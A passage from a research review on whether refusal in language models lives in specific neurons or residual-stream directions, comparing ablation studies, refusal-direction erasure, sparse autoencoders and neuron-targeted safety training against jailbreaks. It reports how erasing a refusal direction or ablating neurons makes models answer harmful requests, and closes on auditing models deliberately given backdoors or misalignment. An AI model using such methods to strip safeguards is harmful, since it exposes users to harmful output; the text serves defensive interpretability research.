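1. They kept only the part of the new weight change that lay inside the candidate subspace. This preserved more of the gain in mathematics than random directions did, but also more of the gain in harmfulness.
2. They removed that part from the mixed training instead, hoping to remove the harm and keep the mathematics. Both declined together.
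3. They compared the main directions of the different weight changes. Harmful training overlapped more with mathematics training than with the reversal of alignment, although the last two should both make a model less safe.

In a fourth test, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the models' internal activations on mathematics problems and on two sets of harmful prompts. The activations for the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those for the mathematics problems. They conclude that safety has no linear subspace of its own.

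Their results are a little less uniform than this conclusion suggests. In Qwen2.5 7B, the full mixed training raised mathematical accuracy from 74 to 81 per cent and harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96 on a five-point scale. Keeping only the top quarter of the alignment directions gave the same accuracy as keeping a random quarter, 75 per cent, but harmfulness was 1.56 with the alignment directions and about 1.40 with the random quarter. Harmfulness therefore rose more than twice as much with the alignment directions, so they seem partly specific to safety in this model. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, harmfulness was almost the same for all three choices of directions.

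This may be limited evidence about neurons, because the candidate subspaces contain the largest weight changes, which need not be the ones that matter most for refusal. Alignment also changes tone, format and helpfulness, so a small change that controls refusal could fall outside the top directions.

The overlap measure would also miss a small mechanism. Suppose the activations on each set of prompts span 100 directions, and any two sets share 95 of them because all the prompts are English text. If the two harmful sets also share one direction that signals harm, their overlap rises only from 0.95 to 0.96. A single direction, or a few neurons, could therefore control refusal without noticeably changing the overlap.

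The study is more relevant to plans to protect safety during later training. If useful and harmful training change the weights in much the same directions, blocking those directions will also block useful learning. This fits the Llama 2 experiment in which Wei and colleagues froze most of the weights and refusals still disappeared after fine-tuning. The study does not show that the finished model uses the same neurons for refusal and for mathematics.

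### Training can concentrate refusal or spread it

Two studies from August 2026 suggest that whether refusal is localised in a model depends partly on how developers trained it.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, starts from the repetitive wording of refusals. Let $h$ be the final residual stream just before the reply begins, and let $r$ be the first token of the refusal in the training data. The gradient of the training loss with respect to $h$ is

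$$g = -w_r + \sum_k p_k w_k$$

where $w_k$ is the unembedding vector of token $k$ and $p_k$ is the model's current probability for it. Training moves the activation in the opposite direction, towards $w_r$. If nearly every refusal begins with "I", nearly every harmful prompt contributes a push towards the same vector.

To measure this concentration, Labunets uses the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that share the total about equally. For a matrix with singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$, it is

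$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

For the table of first tokens in a training set, the stable rank equals 1 divided by the share of the most common token. If 60 of 80 refusals begin with "I", it is 80/60, or about 1.3. With 16 different first tokens used five times each, it is 16. The gradients are less varied than this, because the second term in $g$ also matters and later processing changes the result.

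In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, the activation differences between harmful and harmless prompts had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3 across 60 prompts. Labunets then fine-tuned the model to refuse 40 chemistry prompts, using between 1 and 16 openings. More openings raised the stable rank and made refusal less dependent on a single direction. Removing that direction lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points in the model trained with 8 openings and at most 37.5 points in the model trained with 16, a difference of only seven refusals on 40 prompts.

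The chemistry prompts were harmless, so the training taught the model to refuse requests it should answer. Its other side effects are unclear, because Labunets measured refusal and harmfulness but not general ability. The result also concerns directions in the residual stream, not neurons. A thousand neurons could each add a little along one direction, which would give a stable rank of 1 without any small set of refusal neurons.

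Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, tried to spread refusal over more MLP neurons. They ranked neurons by gradient × activation on complete refusals, keeping only contributions that supported refusing. They then retrained the model with the top 8,000 neurons switched off, along with a random 15 per cent of the remaining activations at each step so that the model could not come to depend on a new small group. The training data included harmful requests with refusals and ordinary requests with answers. After training, they switched every neuron back on.

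These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The attacks used a fresh ranking for each version of the model:

| Measure | Original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons removed before refusal degraded to a fixed threshold | 183 | 8,004 |
| Harmful compliance with about 3,700 top neurons removed | 89% | 3% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| School-level mathematics problems solved | 74% | 81% |

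The first row measures concentration most directly, and its value rose almost 44-fold. But Qwen2.5-7B has about 530,000 MLP neurons, so refusal went from depending on 0.03 per cent of them to 1.5 per cent, which is still a small set by the standards of most localisation studies. Reaching the threshold also can't mean that the model has completely lost refusal, since in another test the retrained model answered only 12 per cent of harmful requests after losing more than 10,000 neurons.

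Switching neurons off during training probably did not cause most of the improvement. When Xie and colleagues retrained the model without these interruptions, or with only one of the two kinds, it complied with between 7 and 12 per cent of harmful requests under the same attack. Ordinary fine-tuning on their data therefore accounts for most of the fall from 89 per cent, and the interruptions for the last few percentage points. They report the 8,004 figure only for the full method, so ordinary fine-tuning may have spread refusal over more neurons too.

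The retraining updated about 75 per cent of the model's weights. It took 15 minutes and 61 gigabytes of memory, which is little for a developer but much more than editing a few neurons would take. The method was also sensitive to how many neurons it switched off. When it switched off 1,000 instead of 8,000, the model complied with no harmful requests under the main attack but answered only 32.5 per cent of harmless prompts.

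Retraining a model to spread refusal over more neurons did not always spread it over more directions. When Xie and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the residual stream, the original Qwen2.5-7B answered 96 per cent of harmful requests and the retrained version still answered 92 per cent. In Llama 3.2 3B, the same retraining lowered the figure from 42 to 5 per cent. Refusal in the retrained Qwen model therefore still depended on a single direction, even though it was hard to remove by ablating neurons.

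## Should the search be for neurons, or for directions and learned features?

Refusal can depend on one direction in the residual stream without depending on any small set of neurons, because many neurons can add to the same direction. In a stream with only two coordinates, for example, the refusal signal might be the stream's dot product with the direction (0.6, 0.8). Thirty neurons each add 0.1 to the first coordinate, and forty others each add 0.1 to the second. Together they bring the stream to (3, 4), so the signal is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.

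If the model refuses whenever the signal is above 2.5, a researcher could end refusal by erasing that one direction. If they switched off neurons instead, they would need to switch off at least 32 of the 70, because no neuron contributes more than 0.08. Refusal in this model is therefore concentrated in one direction but spread over many neurons. Xie and colleagues' retrained Qwen model behaved similarly. It still refused after thousands of neurons were removed, but stopped refusing when one direction was removed.

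Ablation would also have a side effect that erasing the refusal direction avoids. Suppose the direction at right angles to it, (0.8, −0.6), represents that a request is in French. The first group of neurons adds 2.4 to this signal and the second subtracts 2.4, so the total is zero. Ablating 32 neurons from the second group raises the total to 1.92, and the model may start to treat an English request as French. A researcher might conclude that refusal is entangled with language, although the two directions are at right angles.

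### Why researchers turned away from neurons

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds strongly to inputs that seem unrelated. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Goodfire, October 2026), Cammarata recalls the best-known example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, but 100 form 4,950. The scheme works only if few concepts are active at once, because the combinations can interfere with each other. If a cat and a chair are both present, all three neurons fire, and bread appears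 to be present too.

Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents harm by the activations (0.6, 0.8) and French by (0.8, −0.6). Both neurons respond to both concepts, but there are only two concepts and they don't interfere. A researcher could separate them completely by choosing different axes, which is impossible when there are more concepts than neurons.

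To untangle concepts in superposition, researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separate network that rewrites a vector of activations $x$ as a combination of a few items from a long list of learned features:

$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad x \approx b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_k f_k d_k$$

Here $f$ has many more entries than $x$, but training and the function $g$ keep most of them at zero. Each feature $k$ has a fixed direction $d_k$, so an SAE produces a large dictionary of directions. A transcoder is similar, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reproducing a single vector.

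Two results from 2023 made this approach attractive. As Cammarata recounts, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* rated the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer model, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. An OpenAI project that used a language model to explain neurons found about 1.7 per cent of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

Learned features have their own problems. Arora and colleagues point out that an SAE reproduces activations imperfectly, leaving an error term that nobody can interpret, and that applying SAEs throughout a model's training takes extra computation. A readable feature also may not reflect anything the network has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) includes SAEs among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

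### One refusal direction, or several?

The strongest early evidence for directions came from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, which studied 13 older chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers subtracted the average residual stream on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. They did this at several layers and token positions, then chose the direction that best controlled refusal with the fewest side effects.

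Erasing this direction stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, so the direction was necessary for those refusals. Adding it was enough to make the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, calling yoga "potentially harmful".

The result does not imply that a few neurons are responsible for refusal, because erasing a direction also removes what the token embeddings and attention blocks add to it. One direction also did not always account for all refusals. After erasure, three Llama 2 models complied with 61 to 80 per cent of harmful requests without the default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), but only 4 to 23 per cent with it. The prompt made much less difference in the Qwen models.

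Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found further directions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. They used gradients to adjust the direction itself instead of scoring neurons. They trained each direction so that adding it produced refusals, and erasing it removed refusals without changing replies to harmless requests.

They then looked for whole regions of such directions. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ are two directions at right angles, the region contains every combination

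$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2, \qquad \lambda_1, \lambda_2 \geq 0$$

except zero. This is a quarter of a plane, and the equivalent in more dimensions is a cone. In every model they tested, they found cones with up to five dimensions whose directions affected refusal. As they added dimensions, more of the directions in the cone worked poorly, especially in smaller models.

Two directions at right angles can still affect each other. Erasing one leaves the other unchanged at that point in the network, but later layers can mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues found that erasing a new direction at right angles to the original one weakened the original in later layers. They therefore adopted a stricter test of independence, in which erasing either direction must not change how closely the residual stream aligns with the other at any layer.

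They found several directions that came close to passing, although each one affected refusal less than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing four or more of them together had a larger effect than erasing the original direction. This suggests that refusal has several partly separate routes, so the problem of uniqueness applies to directions as well as neurons. However, they optimised every direction towards the same target replies, which they had produced using the original direction. They acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

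Different kinds of refusal also have different directions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed one direction for each of 11 groups of prompts, including hate speech, requests for professional advice and questions too vague to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, two of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, an angle of roughly 53 to 66 degrees.

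Yet adding any of these directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together, and the directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. Joad and colleagues describe the directions as sharing a single control knob. But at the strengths they report, both refusal rates were close to their maximum, which would hide any differences in how much each direction raised them.

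When they erased the safety direction, safety refusals largely disappeared, but the model still declined 30 to 50 per cent of the prompts that were vague or asked for something it could not do. Their SAE analysis fits this result, since some learned features were active in many kinds of refusal, while others were specific to one style or subject.

### The renewed case for neurons

Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because they used the coordinates of an MLP's output. A rotated set of axes would describe that output equally well. In contrast, the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately, which makes the network's computations more likely to line up with individual hidden units.

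One study compared MLP neurons with SAE features on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The SAEs had eight times as many features as their input vectors had dimensions. With integrated gradients, reproducing the behaviour took somewhat more neurons than SAE features. This gap closed with the relevance-propagation pipeline described earlier, so the neurons were about as sparse a basis as the learned features, at least for simple grammar.

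They also found one neuron with a large effect on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Rescaling its activation changed the top answer from the capital to the state for most of their 50 questions.

Many learned features may simply be individual neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 open transcoders and called a feature a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both closely matched those of a single MLP neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, these features accounted for 58 to 83 per cent of all feature activations, with the highest share in the largest model.

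Neuron features were also more repeatable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, with each pair differing only in random seed. In transcoders with about 32,000 features, roughly 9,800 appeared in both, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. Making the transcoders about 30 times wider raised the number of repeated features only to 22,000. At that width, slightly more than half of the repeated features did not match a neuron, so neurons don't account for all the repeatable features a transcoder learns.

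Learned features did better than neurons on very specific concepts. For 76 per cent of the 1,500 two-word phrases tested, the best transcoder feature for a phrase responded most strongly to that phrase, while neurons almost never did. On a prompt about the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B used three polysemantic neurons, and the transcoder combined neurons into features specific to red. A search limited to single neurons could similarly fail to find a clean representation of a particular dangerous substance, even if the model has one.

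Shabalin and Piotrowski found neurons about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when they looked only at the strongest activations, but harder when they sampled the whole range. This matters for attribution because gradient × activation can give a weakly active neuron a high score if its gradient is large. The neuron may then be doing something that a description based on its strongest activations leaves out.

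### Does each neuron have one job?

Cammarata goes further and argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. Each neuron has two "poles", one for each sign of its activation. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

On this account, a seemingly arbitrary mixture is often a single concept that broadened during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and accepts that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are counted and what qualifies as one thing.

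*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper from Goodfire, provides more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its MLPs into many smaller "experts" and sends each token to only a few of them. When the researchers kept the strongest 7.8 per cent of expert-neuron activations on each token and set the rest to zero, the model's average prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent.

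They also grouped each neuron's activations by the circuits in which it took part. Most neurons had either one such group or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, and the researchers tested how well these predicted the neurons' behaviour:

- A model that read the description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.
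- Activations simulated from the description repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron, when it was strongly active.
- Text written from the description could activate the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation is the most convincing of these tests because the description has to capture something the model uses. Random text is an easy comparison because even a vague description such as "violence" would distinguish a bomb threat from a recipe, though not from a history of the First World War.

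Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, looked instead at what neurons add to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that contributes "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates this neuron does not mention John.

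By this standard, neurons were rarely polysemantic. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled. Across most of the network, a neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to another layer.

They read the outputs with the J-lens, which averages, over many token positions, how small changes inside the model affect its output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions have very noisy gradients that corrupt this average, so the 1 per cent figure depends partly on the quality of the J-lens.

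Shone and Dunlap's result on facts is the most relevant to safety neurons. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so it was still readable despite being spread out. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses neurons chosen in this way to detect harmful text, steer models and audit fine-tuned ones.

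### A smaller share but a larger number

The Goodfire paper's sparsity figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss and counted how many neurons each model had to keep on each token.

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was about 20 times higher. The number rose in all four families of dense models, which use the whole of each MLP for every token:

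| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The study also found that the Goodfire figure of 7.8 per cent leaves out a shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues did not prune. If that expert is counted, their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together would reduce the share needed to 12 per cent.

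In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the model routes tokens to experts. A neuron that receives only tokens from computer code will look specialised in code whatever it computes. inneratom-ai has not yet checked whether routing has the same effect in the model that Goodfire studied.

A model needs these hundreds of thousands of neurons for all its predictions on a token, including grammar and word meaning, but a few hundred of them could still control refusal. Pruning could also damage refusal while raising average loss only slightly. If one token in 10,000 opens a refusal and the loss on those tokens starts at the average, doubling it would raise the overall loss by only 0.01 per cent.

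### Readable neurons and safety

The dispute is mainly about whether individual neurons can be interpreted, which is separate from how many neurons a behaviour needs. A neuron with a clear description, such as "begins an apology", may be one of hundreds that contribute to a refusal, and it may also be active when the model apologises for a mistake. The description would not show that the model needs this neuron to refuse, or that no other set of neurons could produce the refusal.

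Readability is still useful when the located set is large or not unique. If a gradient method ranks 200 neurons highly, good descriptions could help researchers separate those that respond to danger from those that promote "Sorry" or support grammar. They could then ablate each group and measure the effect on complete replies, instead of treating all 200 as one mechanism. A direction may be more convenient for measuring or changing refusal as a whole, but it can't be divided this way until someone traces which components add to it.

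The descriptions would have to be accurate on the prompts that matter for safety. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used and calls for tests on jailbreaks, malicious prompts and gibberish. A neuron that looks like a harm detector on ordinary text might not activate when a user disguises a harmful request as fiction, and no one could tell this from its description.

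## Does knowing the neurons help to repair or protect a model?

If a small set of neurons is responsible for refusal, training only those neurons should make a model safer than training the same number of random ones, and protecting them should preserve refusal while the rest of the model changes. Several repair methods that use located neurons work well, but their developers have rarely tried the same training on random neurons.

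### The warning from factual knowledge

This problem arose in research on facts before it arose in research on refusal. Dai and colleagues linked certain MLP neurons to facts such as "Canada's capital is Ottawa". Setting those neurons to zero made the right answer less likely and left other words largely unaffected, and they concluded that MLPs store knowledge. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) re-examines these neurons and questions that conclusion. A neuron might, for example, make "Ottawa" more likely in any sentence about Canadian politics. Silencing it would make the model less likely to name the capital correctly, although the neuron holds only a pattern of word use.

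*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared whole layers and found that where a fact seemed to be located did not predict where editing it worked best. The paper points out that researchers often check a localisation by editing the located component and seeing whether the behaviour changes. That check can't show whether the edit had to be made there or would have worked better elsewhere.

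An edit can succeed outside the location that attribution identifies, because it only has to get the new answer into the residual stream before the model produces its output. Edits at many layers can do that without repairing the original mechanism.

### Random components can work as well

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, demonstrate the problem most clearly. They studied truthfulness in the attention heads of Alpaca-7B, an older model. Following an earlier method, they trained a probe on each of the model's 1,024 heads and selected the 16 whose outputs best separated true answers from false ones. They then edited each selected head by adding a fixed vector based on the difference between its average outputs for true and false answers. These edits made the model's answers more truthful, while the same kind of edit at random heads often had no noticeable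 effect. The difference was highly significant, so the selected heads seemed to play a special role in truthfulness.

Wang and Veitch then trained the edits instead of fixing them in advance. If $o$ is the combined output of all the heads in a layer, and $W$ is the matrix that writes this output to the residual stream, the trained edit adds

$$(a \cdot o)\,W b$$

to the stream. Training chooses both vectors. The dot product $a \cdot o$ sets the strength of the edit, and $b$ sets its direction and is zero everywhere except at the selected heads. At the 16 located heads, this worked about as well as training with no restriction on which heads to use. But it often worked just as well at 16 random heads.

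The fixed vectors made the first comparison unfair because they came from the same activations as the probes. A head whose output barely separates true from false answers gets a noisy vector, so editing the head with that vector has little effect, even if a better vector would work well.

Wang and Veitch also trained edits at 24 random heads, one at a time. Five of these edits matched unrestricted training, and none of the five heads had high probe accuracy. This rules out a single privileged head, although the other 19 edits did not do as well. The edits were also less restricted than "a single head" suggests, because only $b$ is confined to the chosen head and the strength of the edit can depend on the output of every head in the layer.

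The same could easily happen with MLP neurons, because training can give a neuron a new function. Suppose a neuron's gate product is 3.0 and its linear input product is 0.1 on both harmful and harmless requests, so its activation is about 0.3 on both. If the residual stream already distinguishes the two kinds of request, training can change the input vector so that the linear input product rises to 0.8 on harmful requests only. This raises the activation on those requests by 2.0. If the dot product of the output vector and the margin direction is 0.4, the neuron now adds 0.8 points more to the refusal margin on harmful requests than it did before training.

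A successful trained edit therefore shows that the chosen neurons are sufficient once they have suitable new weights. It does not show whether they produced the behaviour before the edit, or whether editing other neurons would have worked equally well. Ablation is less prone to this problem because it switches neurons off without training them. The earlier comparisons between ablating located and random components are still evidence about the original models.

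### Safety training confined to a few rows and columns

Zhao and colleagues followed their ablation experiments with a training method called SN-Tune. It updates only the rows and columns that their gradient-free selector picks out, about 0.5 per cent of the parameters, using 50 examples of refusals to harmful questions. Training takes between two and four minutes. They measured the harmful-compliance rate on direct requests and on three kinds of automated jailbreak, and compared SN-Tune with circuit breakers, a rival method that trains a model to interrupt its own harmful output:

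| Model | Before | SN-Tune | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B v1.5 | 93.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.5% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 70.8% | 4.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, base | 98.8% | 5.3% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 100% | 13.5% | 92.5% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base | 100% | 13.8% | 87.5% |

The improvement carried over from harmful questions to jailbreaks, and accuracy on general tests did not fall. But Zhao and colleagues used random rows and columns only in their ablation experiments. They did not train a random set for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the choice of rows and columns.

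Before SN-Tune, the base models answered almost every harmful request, so the selected rows and columns can't have been producing many refusals. SN-Tune seems to have taught the models to refuse by training those rows and columns, and training others might have worked just as well.

Training only a small set of neurons also didn't protect the model's other abilities by itself. Zhao and colleagues normally made one pass through the 50 examples. When they made ten passes with the Llama 2 base model, its harmful-compliance rate fell to zero, but so did its score on general tests.

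### A larger test on jailbreaks

Behrouzi and colleagues tested their method, NeST, on more models and more varied attacks. Within each layer, they take the units that their probe selected (each one of an MLP neuron's two dot products) and group those that respond to similar prompts. They then learn one update vector for each group and add it to the weights of every unit in the group:

$$w_i' = w_i + u_{c(i)}$$

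Here $c(i)$ is the group containing unit $i$. The published weight counts imply that NeST changes about 1,600 units in Qwen2.5-7B, or 0.15 per cent of the total. Because the units in a group share an update, there are even fewer values to learn.

The training data contained direct harmful requests with refusals, and an equal number of harmless questions with helpful answers. The main test used 1,000 jailbreak prompts from a collection called WildJailbreak, which disguise the request through role play, indirect wording and similar tricks. These are the average harmful-compliance rates for ten text models:

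| Method | WildJailbreak | Second jailbreak benchmark | WildJailbreak, with Llama Guard as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 44.5% | 38.7% | 17.0% |
| NeST | 1.1% | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Small LoRA update | 7.6% | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.0% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| SN-Tune, repeated by Behrouzi and colleagues | 50.4% | 33.2% | 11.2% |

NeST's gains held when the kind of prompt changed. They also held in four models that accept images, where the average rate fell from 55.3 to 1.1 per cent across several settings, including requests written inside an image.

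LoRA is the most useful baseline for judging localisation, because it makes a small, general update to the MLPs without locating anything. It achieved about 85 per cent of NeST's improvement on WildJailbreak, and 96 per cent when Llama Guard was the judge, so most of the benefit seems to come from the training data. NeST did learn only about a tenth as many weights as LoRA on average. However, Behrouzi and colleagues' main experiments don't test whether this efficiency comes from the choice of units, because they don't include a version of NeST with the same number of random units in each layer.

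They vary how strictly they select units. The average rate on WildJailbreak was 0.5 per cent with a loose threshold, 1.1 per cent with the standard one and 3.7 per cent with a strict one. They infer that the strict threshold leaves out neurons critical for safety. But a strict threshold also leaves fewer units to train, which could weaken the result whichever units it excluded.

The side effects are modest but not negligible. Average accuracy fell from 61 to 57 per cent on MMLU and from 74 to 69 per cent on a set of science questions. The trained models refused only 0.9 per cent of 500 harmless prompts, but these were reasoning questions from the same collection as the harmless training examples. A better test would use harmless requests that sound dangerous. Eswar and colleagues' edited models refused many requests of this kind.

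SN-Tune's poor results here are hard to reconcile with the original ones. On Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered harmful compliance from 69.4 to 67.6 per cent according to the main judge, but from 28.7 to 2.4 per cent according to Llama Guard. The repetition also departed from the original method in at least one model, Phi-4-mini, where it trained about 600 million of the 3.8 billion weights, or 16 per cent, compared with Zhao and colleagues' half a per cent. These results aren't enough to conclude that SN-Tune fails or that NeST found the better neurons.

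### Repairs that start from gradient scores

Pan and colleagues' method, NeuronTune, uses integrated gradients to choose which MLP neurons to adjust. The integration path runs from a neuron's activation on a harmful question alone to its activation on the same question with an attack added. To save computation, they use only one example from each of three classes of attack. They then multiply each selected neuron's activation by a learned factor, which starts above 1 for safety neurons and below 1 for neurons that support general usefulness.

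NeuronTune raised the share of attack prompts with a safe outcome in all four models, including from 39 to 92 per cent in Llama 2 7B and from 11 to 50 per cent in the more recent Llama 3.1 8B. Afterwards, the models refused at most 4 per cent of ordinary harmless requests. Pan and colleagues report that the method also works on a second set of harmful prompts. However, their three classes of attack come from the same earlier work as their main benchmark, so the results provide little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of attack.

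When NeuronTune was run on Llama 3.1 8B without the step that locates neurons, 8.5 per cent of outcomes were safe, slightly below the unmodified model's 10.8 per cent. This would be good evidence that the location matters if the method adjusted random neurons instead, but which neurons it adjusted is not stated in the main text.

Another result suggests the safety neurons weren't responsible for the whole effect. When Pan and colleagues kept the number of safety neurons fixed and suppressed more of the "useful" ones, safety also improved, though by less. They suggest that some neurons serve both purposes. Suppressing useful neurons might also make a model less able to give any detailed answer, including a harmful one. Two other variants of the method reached safety scores of 94 and 99 per cent but produced much less varied text, so a badly damaged model can still get a high safety score.

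Gradients are difficult to use here because an open-ended reply to an attack has no single correct text to score. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Neuronal Insights into LLM Attacks*, therefore use a gradient score based on similarity to select neurons for a particular attack, then fine-tune only those neurons. They report safe rates above 90 per cent, in some cases close to 100, with general performance preserved.

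Their most interesting claim is that some "interference neurons" hinder safety improvements when fine-tuned along with the rest. If so, choosing which neurons to train does more than save computation. But it wouldn't show that the located neurons are especially suited to repair. A random selection that avoided the interference neurons might do as well, and the headline safe rates include no such comparison. Because the method selects neurons for specific attacks, a model tuned against one attack may also not resist another, though Shi and colleagues find "universal" neurons that several attacks exploit, which makes some carry-over plausible.

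### Does protection survive later training?

Protecting a model means preserving its safety while it is trained for some other purpose, which is a harder test than adding safety through repair. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, freezing the most important safety weights in Llama 2 largely failed to preserve the model's safety.

Zhao and colleagues tried a different approach. They reasoned that later training mostly changes the foundation neurons, which support general tasks, and damages safety wherever these overlap with the safety neurons. Their variant, RSN-Tune, therefore trains only the safety neurons outside the overlap. They located the foundation neurons by running the same selector on Wikipedia text. After the safety training, they fine-tuned two models on mathematics and measured harmful compliance:

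| Safety training before the mathematics | Llama 2 7B Chat | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 79% |
| SN-Tune, all safety neurons | 38% | 72% |
| RSN-Tune, without foundation neurons | 26% | 41% |

SN-Tune gave almost no lasting protection. It had reduced Mistral's compliance with direct harmful requests to zero, but the mathematics training apparently raised it to 72 per cent. RSN-Tune did considerably better without reducing the gain in mathematics, but the models still answered many more harmful requests than before the mathematics training. Zhao and colleagues say that too few safety neurons lie outside the foundation group to prevent the loss completely.

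The improvement from SN-Tune to RSN-Tune suggests that it matters which neurons safety training changes, but the benefit could come from avoiding the foundation neurons rather than from choosing safety neurons. Training random rows and columns outside the foundation group would distinguish the two explanations. If the random ones held up equally well, a developer would need to know which parts of the model later training changes, but not which neurons are responsible for safety.

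Behrouzi and colleagues instead repaired models after fine-tuning had damaged their safety. They took ten models that other developers had fine-tuned for uses such as medicine, finance and programming. On average, these answered 53.8 per cent of jailbreak prompts, compared with 44.5 per cent for the original models. Behrouzi and colleagues reused the units and groups they had found in each original model and trained new updates for them, which lowered the average to 0.8 per cent.

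This could be very useful to a developer, because the search doesn't have to be repeated for every new version. But it doesn't test protection, which would require applying NeST first, fine-tuning the model for another purpose, and checking whether refusal survived. Successful reuse also doesn't prove that the same units still carried refusal in the fine-tuned models, since the new training could have given them that role. Protection depends more on having the right list than repair does, because a repair can succeed with any set that training can recruit, while protecting one set leaves every alternative exposed. Searches with different datasets often return different sets.

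### Using neurons to watch and audit a model

Located neurons can also be useful without being changed. In the second of their November 2026 posts, Shone and Dunlap used individual MLP neurons in open-weight models to detect harmful text. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons, based on the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions, and estimates of what each neuron contributes to the output. The detector therefore needed no labelled examples or training of its own.

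These detectors generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so a developer who already has good labels would do better to train a classifier. Neurons seem more useful for a new kind of harm that nobody has labelled yet. When Shone and Dunlap added neurons' output vectors to change a model's behaviour, this worked about as well as trained methods. This is again evidence that the vectors are sufficient to produce a behaviour, but that behaviour may normally arise in another way.

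Shone and Dunlap's most distinctive result comes from comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so each neuron has an obvious counterpart, and an auditor can look for the ones that changed. They tested this on models that researchers had deliberately given hidden problems. Some had backdoors, some had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, and others had picked up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and Shone and Dunlap also developed methods to search the weights for them.

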